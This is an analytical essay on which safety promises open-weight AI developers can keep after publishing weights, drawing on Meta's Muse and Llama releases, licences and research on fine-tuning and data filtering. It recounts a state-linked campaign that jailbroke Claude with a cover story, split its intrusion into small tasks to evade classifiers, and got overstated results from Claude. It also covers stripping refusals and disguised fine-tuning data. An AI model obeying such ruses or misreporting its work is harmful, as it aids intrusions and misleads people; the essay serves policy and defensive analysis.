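# Safety promises that open-weight AI developers cannot make or keep after release

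## What a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Most of the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, instead run on computers their developers control, and people use them over the internet. Developers of both kinds publicly promise to watch for misuse, ban people who abuse the system, repair dangerous faults, and test models before release and report the results.

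Many of these promises depend on the model staying under the developer's control. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing set of risk procedures for advanced AI to open-weight models. They noted that many of the procedures depend on the developer still being able to restrict access, monitor use or undo a release, which they call "developer-side control". The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself, and it does not argue against openness.

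Meta is a useful company to study here because it publishes the weights of some models and withholds the weights of others.

### One request, followed twice

A language model is a very long calculation. Software converts text into numbers, combines them with the model's own numbers, called weights or parameters, and predicts the text that should follow. Training sets the weights at great expense, but afterwards anyone who has the file of weights can run the calculation with ordinary software. The file can be surprisingly small. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), so the model runs on a personal computer with a single consumer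 graphics card.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". The term is loose, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model, but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Suppose someone asks a model to look for a security hole in server software. The person may maintain the software or want to break into it, and the request could be worded the same way in either case.

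A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. A user first opens an account, and the developer can ask for proof of identity or turn the user away. The developer can log each request and filter it for harmful uses. The model then answers, or refuses if its training leads it to. The developer can filter the answer before sending it back, and can add a watermark or label to generated content. Later, a reviewer who finds forty similar requests in the account's history, each aimed at a different company's server, can suspend the account. If the model proves far too good at helping burglars, the developer can change it overnight for every user.

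These powers have limits. A hosted developer can read a request but has to guess its purpose, and Tse and colleagues grant that such developers see only a little of what people do with the answers. Hosted models are also open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's training to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in their technical survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that open-weight models share this weakness.

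A user can download a model's weights from a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. The site can count the download, but that may be the last record it or the developer has of that copy. The model then runs on the user's machine, so the developer has no log of requests and no account to suspend. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for a user who has the model, and the same is true of watermarks.

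The model's own training to refuse remains after release because it is part of the weights. Users can erode it with fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Still, it is the one safeguard that a developer can be sure of shipping, and Meta accordingly gave Muse Spark Open, a much larger model than Glimmer, extra safety training before publishing it in October 2026. The purpose, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch machine-learning software, was to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails".

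In an intermediate case, another company downloads the weights and offers the model as its own service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven platforms that do this, including Groq, OpenRouter and Together AI. These hosts can reintroduce accounts, logs and filters, but the hosts control them, not Meta. Any control Meta keeps over the hosts is contractual, through the licence. A user turned away by one host can try another or download the weights.

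### Why release runs one way

A company that hosts a model can publish the weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" and treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The files cost almost nothing to copy, and each copy is as good as the original and runs without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the weights from Hugging Face, new users can no longer get them from that page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

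Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, however, and people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to. A model can become much harder to get once its developer stops serving it, but people who already have the weights can keep using them.

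In March 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that users had downloaded Llama, the company's earlier open-weight family, a billion times, a figure that PYMNTS repeated in *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Downloads don't show how many people used Llama or how many copies are still in use. When Meta turned to closed models a year later, it could change only its future releases and could not recall the copies of Llama already downloaded.

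A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take most of its precautions before release, which makes the decision to release more consequential. A developer that hosts its model can also take precautions afterward, by watching what happens and correcting its mistakes.

### Three questions to put to a promise

It would be too simple to conclude that open-weight developers can promise nothing. Some commitments depend on the lost powers and others do not, and three questions are enough to tell them apart:

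1. What act does the developer promise?
2. What must the developer see or control to perform it?
3. Does the developer still have that after release?

The promise "We will keep criminals from using our model" describes an outcome that no developer can guarantee, whether or not it hosts the model. "We will suspend accounts that we find committing crimes with our model" describes an act, so we can ask what the developer needs to carry it out.

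Consider a promise to publish test results. The act is to put out a document. For that the developer needs the results and somewhere to post them, and it has both after release, however many copies are in circulation. Muse Spark Open offers a live case. Meta posted detailed results in a model card, the document that accompanies a published model, and said on 15 October 2026 that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Nothing about the downloads prevents Meta from keeping its word, and any outsider can check whether the report has appeared. (The vagueness of "soon" is another matter. It leaves no particular day on which the report would be late.)

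A developer cannot keep a promise to ban abusive users once it publishes a model's weights. To ban someone, the developer must be able to identify which requests come from that person and block their access to the model. It can do both through accounts on a hosted service, but it can do neither when someone runs a downloaded copy.

A company can sometimes ban a person from using some copies of its models but not others. Meta's developer site offers Muse Spark 1.3 through the Meta Model API, which lets other people's software use the model, and through a coding tool called Muse Code. Meta can ban people from these and any other services it hosts, but someone it bans could be running Muse Spark Open the same day, on suitable hardware or through another company's service.

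None of this shows how much a promise is worth. A developer may easily keep a trivial promise after release, and may have kept an important one badly while it still had all the power it needed. The three questions establish only what is possible, but that affects how to read a company's record. If Meta never publishes the promised evaluation report, people can point to the failure, but its record will never show a broken promise to ban the user of a downloaded copy, because it would make no sense for Meta to promise that.

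### What openness offers in return

Open weights have substantial benefits, and some of what the developer loses directly benefits users. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patient records in the building because the developer sees nothing. Tse and colleagues point to this private use, to use in places without a reliable internet connection, and to languages that large developers neglect, for which local groups can fine-tune a model. Using an open-weight model doesn't automatically save money, however. CNA observed in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* that large open-weight models can require a good deal of computing power and expertise.

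Publishing weights also benefits research. Some work on a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights, which a hosted service does not ordinarily give. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best then available. Outsiders can also compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and attack it with the same tools that a real attacker would have. This helps them check the promises that survive release, because once a developer has published its test results and the weights, others can repeat many of the tests without asking permission. They cannot repeat the training unless the developer also releases the data and code, so Casper and colleagues ask for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

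Defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can restrict. *Meta*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, gives an example from the summer of 2026. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's AI agents, because the American models' strict limits on cybersecurity work, which are supposed to stop attackers, also hindered its defense.

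The argument Meta itself presses hardest is about power. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe, and proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The worry about concentration is serious, but it supports open weights more than it supports Meta's programme as a whole. The essay also promises everyone a personal AI agent, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. That would spread access very widely but leave Meta with control, which it would hand over only by publishing the weights.

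A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since these models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers. That helps small laboratories, but it also makes hardware less of a barrier to misuse, at least for running an unmodified model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That caution seems right, and they add that the general benefits cannot decide whether a developer should publish any specific model.

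### Meta's releases, and the promise of August 2026

Meta has changed course twice:

- February 2023: Meta launches Llama, its open-weight family, by the account of Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4, again with open weights.
- 8 April 2026: Meta announces Muse Spark and keeps the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama. Version 1.1 follows in July and version 1.2 in early August, both closed.
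- 10 August 2026: Meta publishes the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year.
- 2 September 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 as a hosted model and does not say whether it will open the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 15 October 2026: Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open.

Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that on the day of the Glimmer release, Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, "in the next few weeks". Meta kept that promise by releasing Muse Spark Open a little over nine weeks later, which is about as long as "a few weeks" can mean. Both the title of the PyTorch team's post and Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, identify version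 1.2 as the starting point.

Because of its added safety training, the published model differs from the one that Meta's customers used in August, so researchers who download it are studying a model closely related to the hosted version. The published model also shares a base model with the hosted Muse Spark 1.3. Shortly before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it wants to keep proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

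## Usage monitoring, account bans and the licences that replace them

A developer can watch for abusive users and ban them if it hosts the model, but it cannot ban anyone from using a downloaded copy. Developers that publish the weights therefore rely on a licence, the legal document that sets out what people may do with the model. Meta attached a long list of forbidden uses to its Llama models, but the licence it chose for Muse Glimmer does not include one.

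### From sign-up to ban

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer serving a model through an API can use "Know Your Customer" methods, a banking term for establishing who a client is before doing business with them. When someone opens an account, the developer might ask only for an email address and a payment card, or it might want a passport or proof that a company exists. Determined criminals can get through with a stolen card or a front company, but the account still ties their requests together, which can be more useful to an investigator than the name on the account.

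The developer then logs what passes through the account. No company has enough staff to read every conversation on a popular service, so developers use classifiers, which are programs (often smaller AI models) that score requests and answers for signs of harm. Because most users are innocent, even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more innocent conversations than criminal ones. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which a hundred are serious attempts at crime. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent conversations would flag 90 criminal conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

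A developer that closed an account for every flag would therefore ban more than a hundred innocent users for each criminal. Human reviewers can judge more accurately because they can also read the account's history, check whether the user's story is consistent, and search for other accounts with the same payment card or network address. If they find abuse, they close the accounts, and some developers later publish what they learned so that others can watch for the same methods.

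### One ban from beginning to end

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one case that went through most of these steps. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

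The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing whether a stolen password worked, and handed them to several copies of Claude at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a security hole, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

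Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop this, and splitting up the work would have helped the attackers evade any classifier that judged one request at a time. Their sustained activity revealed them. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several every second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic could see the pattern because all the requests went to its own computers.

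Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and closed accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It does not say how many accounts were involved or how long the attackers had been active before it noticed.

The ban cut off the attackers' access to Claude through those accounts, but they kept whatever they had already stolen. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had created an extra user account inside a victim's database, which the intruders could use to return without Claude. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Most of the group's other tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security, which Anthropic could not withdraw. The group could also have switched to another company's model, where Anthropic would not have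 seen its activity.

Almost everything publicly known about the case comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing watchful and in presenting its models as powerful. Anthropic's report doesn't identify any victims or list the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let outsiders search their own systems for the same intruders. But Anthropic also admits, against its own interest, that the attackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story, that some of the attacks succeeded, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

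The warning probably helped the victims more than the ban did. An organisation that learns of a break-in can look for the extra account and delete it, change its passwords and find out what the intruders took. Anthropic could warn the victims only because it had the logs.

### The same campaign with a downloaded model

If GTG-1002 had instead downloaded an open-weight model that was good enough for the job, the developer would have had no account to check or close. The thousands of requests would have stayed on the attackers' own computers, so no classifier or reviewer would have seen the pattern. The developer also could not have warned the thirty targets, because it would not have known about the attacks.

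Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a page for people who build products with Llama, says that Meta has no access to what people put into downloaded Llama models or what they get out, unless they give the material to Meta or publish it. The same applies to tools that other companies build with Llama. Meta presents this as reassurance to customers with confidential data, but it equally reassures people who want to misuse the models.

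The victims might still catch the intruders, because a company's security staff can notice a strange login or a large data transfer whatever software the attacker used. But an investigation that starts from the victim's side may never establish which model was involved, or whether there was one. Tse and colleagues say that one of the main risks of open weights is that developers cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular harm back to its source. Developers who cannot do this also learn nothing that would help them make their next model safer.

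### What a developer can still find out

Meta still has some sources of information, including its own hosted service, since some people use both a hosted model and a downloaded one. But Meta learns nothing from the service about people who never sign up.

Other companies that host the models can watch their own customers. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, offers Glimmer as a trial service under terms that NVIDIA wrote, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. For Llama, Meta names a dozen hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and warns that they may add terms of their own. Each host sees only its own customers, which gives an attacker an opening that GTG-1002 would have liked. A group that spread its jobs across five hosts could keep its traffic on each of them small enough to look ordinary. (It could do something similar with several closed models, but it would have to make its software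 work with each of them, whereas the hosts of an open-weight model all serve the same one.)

Download counts give a rough idea of how widely a model has spread. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version of Glimmer, shows 136,783 downloads in a month. That figure leaves out the full-size version, which Meta publishes on another page, and any copies that people pass on. It also differs from the number of users, because one download may serve an entire company and a script may download the same file every night.

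Many people who modify a model publish the result. These public derivatives are the best evidence of what happens to open weights after release, and anyone can inspect them, including the original developer. Casper and colleagues mention research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But public derivatives are a biased sample, since someone who modifies a model to commit fraud has little reason to publish it.

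Even a public derivative can be easy to overlook. The Hugging Face user arpecious offers a model called *Optime 30B*. Its name has no connection with Meta, but its page carries Glimmer's model card, which lists Meta's team as the authors. An investigator could find it by searching the text of model pages for "Glimmer", but not by searching model names alone. If the user had deleted the card, the investigator would have had to examine the model's files.

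A copy's files often show which model it came from. Glimmer's compressed files contain a label that identifies their design as "muse-glimmer", and Meta warns that versions of a popular program for running models cannot load the files if those versions are too old to support the design. Someone who wanted to hide a copy's origin could change the label, but would then have to alter the program to match. The model's dimensions are another clue, though not proof, because a different model could share them. Glimmer has 52 layers, each passing on 6,656 numbers for every piece of text, and a vocabulary of 202,048 items.

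An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Training begins from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. Comparing weights can therefore establish ancestry with great confidence, but it requires access to the suspected derivative's weights. If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders have to compare its answers to carefully chosen questions with those of the supposed parent, which provides weaker evidence. Comparing weights also fails to detect models that were trained on Llama's answers without copying its weights.

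Even a conclusive match identifies only the model, not who is responsible for what it did. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. They list model tracing as one of five areas in which the field still has basic technical problems to solve.

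Watermarks work on a model's output instead. In a common method for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before the model picks each word, and makes words from one half slightly more likely. The halves change from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. An ordinary passage of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, and a passage with 140 almost certainly has the watermark.

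A hosted developer can watermark everything its model writes and could even use a different key for each account, but the user of a downloaded copy can skip the watermarking step. A developer can try to train the watermark into the weights so that the model favours certain words, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can strip or evade such marks by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how they run it. The mark would also be the same in every copy, so it could not identify a particular user. It would have done little against GTG-1002, which was stealing data rather than publishing text.

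### A licence in place of a ban

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot end a person's access with a ban. It can only withdraw their permission under the licence, and they may go on using the model without it. To enforce the licence, the developer has to discover the misuse, identify the person, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them to act. The licence's legal basis is also uncertain. Software licences normally rest on copyright, which protects what people write, but a computer calculates a model's weights. If copyright does not cover them, the licence is only a contract and binds only those who agreed to it.

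Meta's Llama licences restrict users as much as a licence can. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to obey the law and follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy states that anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 agrees to its terms. It forbids them to use the model, or allow others to use it, for violence, terrorism, the exploitation of children, military work or espionage, among many other purposes.

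Some of the rules cover much more than crime. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the power grid of the city of Burlington. The policy prohibits this because the grid is critical infrastructure, even if the company holds a government certificate for such work. Meta's definition of disinformation also includes false information that misleads people unintentionally, so a careless user could break the rule without knowing.

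For Muse Glimmer, Meta chose the Apache License 2.0, a standard licence that thousands of ordinary software projects use. It is short, and most of it concerns copyright, patents and the lack of any warranty. The main differences are these:

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A long list, which the licence makes binding | No list in the licence |
| Unlawful use | A breach of the licence | Not a breach of the licence, though Meta calls it "out-of-scope" in the model card |
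| Very large companies | Those with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release need separate permission | Same terms as everyone else |
| Companies and individuals based in the EU | No right to use the multimodal models directly, though they may use products built on them | Same terms as everyone else |
| Credit | Products must display "Built with Llama" | People who pass on copies must keep the licence and existing notices, and mark the files they changed |
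| Names of other models | A published model trained or improved with Llama must have a name that begins with "Llama" | No rule |
| Ending the licence | Meta can end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model | Copyright permission is irrevocable, while patent permission ends for users who sue over patents in the work |

The last row matters most for safety. If Meta learned that a fraudster was using Llama 4, it could at least end that person's licence and demand that they delete the model. If the fraudster were using Glimmer, the licence would not let Meta do either, and Meta would have no legal claim of its own based on what the person did with the model. The police could still act, since fraud is a crime whatever the licence.

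The naming rule is a crude way to trace models and works only when people are honest, but it covers a case that comparing weights cannot. A company that trains a new model on text generated by Llama copies none of Llama's weights, yet it must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name if it publishes it. Meta gave this up with Glimmer, so a model can be published under a name like Optime-30B without breaking any naming rule.

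Glimmer comes with its own "Usage Policy". Meta refers developers to it in the model card, and a copy of the card in Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows that Meta keeps the policy in a separate file alongside the weights. Companies that host Glimmer describe its terms differently. Baseten's *Meta AI* describes commercial use and redistribution as subject to the licence's terms "and usage policy", whereas Together AI's *Muse Glimmer* describes a licence "with no restrictions on commercial use, modification, or redistribution".

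The separate policy may add little. The Llama 4 licence requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, so a person who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Apache 2.0 is a standard text that does not mention any Meta policy, and in its card, Meta only tells developers where to find the policy. A user who agreed to the policy might be bound by it as a separate contract. But Apache 2.0 lets anyone pass on copies, and someone who gets Glimmer from a colleague may never have seen the policy. Meta also states in the card that people under 18 are not meant to download or use Glimmer, but it has no means of checking users' ages.

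Meta had a good reason to drop the list of forbidden uses, because even a sensible list is incompatible with an open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, explains in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that such a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of activity. It objected to Llama's licence because the licence restricts some commercial users and includes an acceptable use policy. Developers welcomed the change. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called Glimmer's terms "markedly different from Llama", although she added that the model is not fully open source (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

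The loss of the list probably makes little difference to criminals, who were already breaking the law, but it matters more to organisations that obey licences. The electric company in Burlington could not use Llama 4 to run the grid, but nothing in Apache 2.0 prevents it from using Glimmer. The change also affects companies that host models. Llama's users promise not to "allow others" to break the rules, so a host that ignored abuse by its customers would risk losing its right to offer the model. A host that serves Glimmer has no such duty under Meta's licence, though it may police its customers for its own reasons.

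In both licences, the acceptable use policy is a list of promises that users make to Meta. Meta promises very little in return. It says in general terms that it is "committed to promoting safe and fair use", but does not undertake to look for violations or to act on the ones it finds. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 gives an email address for reporting violations. If someone violates the policy by using Llama for terrorism, Meta has not broken any promise.

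### A Chinese military paper

The Llama policy was publicly tested in November 2024, when the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) described a Chinese research paper published that June. Some of the six researchers who wrote it were from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The team had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions and helping with intelligence work.

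Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also played down the case, saying that the researchers had used a single, outdated model and that China was spending enormous sums on AI anyway. Meta had a point about ChatBIT itself, since the researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue and there was no good evidence that the army found it useful.

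If ChatBIT had been formidable, Meta could have ended the researchers' licence and told them to delete the model, but it would have had no way to check whether they had. It could have sued if it found a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute and a way to enforce the judgment. It could also have barred the researchers from its hosted services, but ChatBIT did not need them. None of these steps would have disabled the copy on the researchers' computers.

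Meta also learned of the case only by luck, because the authors described their work in a published paper and named the model they had started from. A group working in secret would have disclosed neither, so the case that came to light in 2024 was the kind of military use that its authors saw no reason to hide.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The ban on military use was Meta's own rule, so it could grant exceptions. Meta still invites government agencies and others to request permission for prohibited uses, and decides case by case. An American contractor that respects the licence therefore has to ask permission before using Llama for military work, while the Chinese researchers used it without permission.

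### How much hosted monitoring is worth

A defender of open weights could fairly object that this compares a downloaded model with a hosted service at its best. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it, and fooled Claude with a story that a new employee at a security firm might have questioned. A banned user can open another account with a different card, or move to a competitor. Anthropic also cannot see what its users do with other companies' models, so even a determined investigation reveals only part of a campaign.

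Published reports also do not show how much abuse the developers miss. Malpedia, an index of malicious software at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, tags a September 2026 report by Anthropic with 37 labels of the same type as GTG-1002. A high number could mean that Anthropic has become better at finding abuse, or that there is more of it. It cannot show what share of the abuse Anthropic found, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

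These limits make a bare promise to monitor less reassuring, but a hosted developer can still act on the abuse it finds. Even if it catches only one abuser in ten, it can warn that abuser's victims and study the case to catch more next time. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building a system to detect automated attacks earlier. A banned user who comes back has to get past defences informed by the last attempt. The developer of an open-weight model does not see what people do with downloaded copies, so it cannot learn from their abuse in this way.

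The objection about switching models is harder to answer, and open-weight releases make it stronger. A banned user can switch to the next best model, so a ban does the most harm to that user when the best hosted models are far ahead of anything people can download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the most capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. On those estimates, a group that lost access to Claude in September 2025 could have downloaded a model about as capable by September 2026, and no developer could then have banned the group from using it. So when Meta or anyone else publishes a powerful model, it weakens the bans of every company whose hosted models are no better.

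## Restricting fine-tuning

People who download a model can also change it. Fine-tuning, or further training, can erode a model's refusals, but it is also one of the most useful things people can do with open weights, and some developers of closed models sell it as a service. A developer that hosts its model can promise to stop customers from fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, and has several ways to try. A developer that publishes the weights can only act before release, either by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model or by training it to resist later changes.

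### How a hosted developer controls fine-tuning

Suppose a bank wants a model that writes letters in the bank's style. It uploads a few thousand old letters to the developer, which trains a copy of its model on them. The copy stays on the developer's computers, and the bank uses it through an API.

The developer can intervene before, during and after fine-tuning. It can run a classifier over an uploaded file and reject the file if it contains instructions for making explosives. During training, it can add its own examples to reinforce the model's refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for measuring how well models withstand tampering, also describes repairs the developer can make after training, such as another round of safety training or small edits to the weights. Finally, the developer can test the fine-tuned copy with harmful requests and refuse to serve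 it if it answers too many.

The final test is worth running even on an honest customer's model. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, and Hossain and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. Fine-tuning on the bank's letters might make the model more likely to help a fraudster, even if the letters contain nothing objectionable.

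Safeguards on hosted fine-tuning can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undid a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Some harmful training data can be disguised well enough to pass a provider's screening, and they consider detecting it an open problem. The resulting harmful behaviour may stay hidden until a particular trigger appears, so a test of the fine-tuned model could miss it too.

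When the screening fails, though, the harmful copy is still on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter its answers, read its logs and delete it.

A developer that plans to publish the weights later might even leave the screening off for a while. Casper and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service can act as a trial before full release. The developer would want to see what people try to do with the model, and customers who face no restrictions have little reason to disguise their data.

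### When the user does the training

If the bank downloads an open-weight model instead, it can train the model on its own machines. The developer never receives the letters or the finished copy, so it cannot reject the letters, test the copy or refuse to serve it. Hossain and colleagues conclude that defences applied during or after fine-tuning mainly help companies that run the fine-tuning themselves. A careful bank could choose to apply these defences, but a criminal training the model for harmful use would not.

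People who hold a model's weights can remove its trained-in refusals quickly and cheaply, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of methods by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its guardrails have appeared since its release. The number of versions is little evidence of harm, since some of the people who publish them are hobbyists or researchers annoyed by needless refusals. But it does show that users can now choose to run gpt-oss without the refusals OpenAI trained into it.

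### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may still contain the explanation. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can make that knowledge accessible again. If the model had never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it from the beginning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each model had 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from the full collection and others from a filtered version.

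The filter had two stages. The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A small classifier then checked any training document containing two or more of these terms to determine whether the text as a whole was dangerous or only mentioned, say, pathogens in a harmless context. More than 90 percent of documents did not need this second check, so filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase.

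The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, which avoided handling real weapons information. A flaw in the set let anyone score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team removed the items that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

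O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 training steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted throughout, which they describe as more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated the rival defences. This matters for users like the bank, who don't want to make their models dangerous.

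Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They expect finding good training material to be a bigger obstacle, which they think could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has yet worked out how much effort it would take to assemble a truly dangerous dataset, or how well it would work. Well-funded groups could pay that much, and Tse and colleagues worry about these groups most with very large models.

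Filtering also failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models had no dangerous knowledge of their own, but they answered well by using the abstracts. A user with a search tool could exploit this, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning defeated it. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that contained the relevant information.

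A developer that hosts its model could use the same weakness to its advantage. It could train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for biologists it trusts. An open-weight developer can't control access this way after release, because anyone with the weights can connect the model to their own database.

### How far filtering extends

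The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, handled only text, had no chatbot training, and performed worse than other open models of their size. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many weights.

Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of discarding whole documents. A news report about farming that mentions *E. coli* in passing would lose only its medical words.

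An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the largest filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were discarded, it would have needed about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models also did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but other subjects were unaffected.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training. In their largest model, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after filtering out the words as after unlearning. But for every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training. Their largest model was also smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes they tested to apply to a model like Muse Spark Open.

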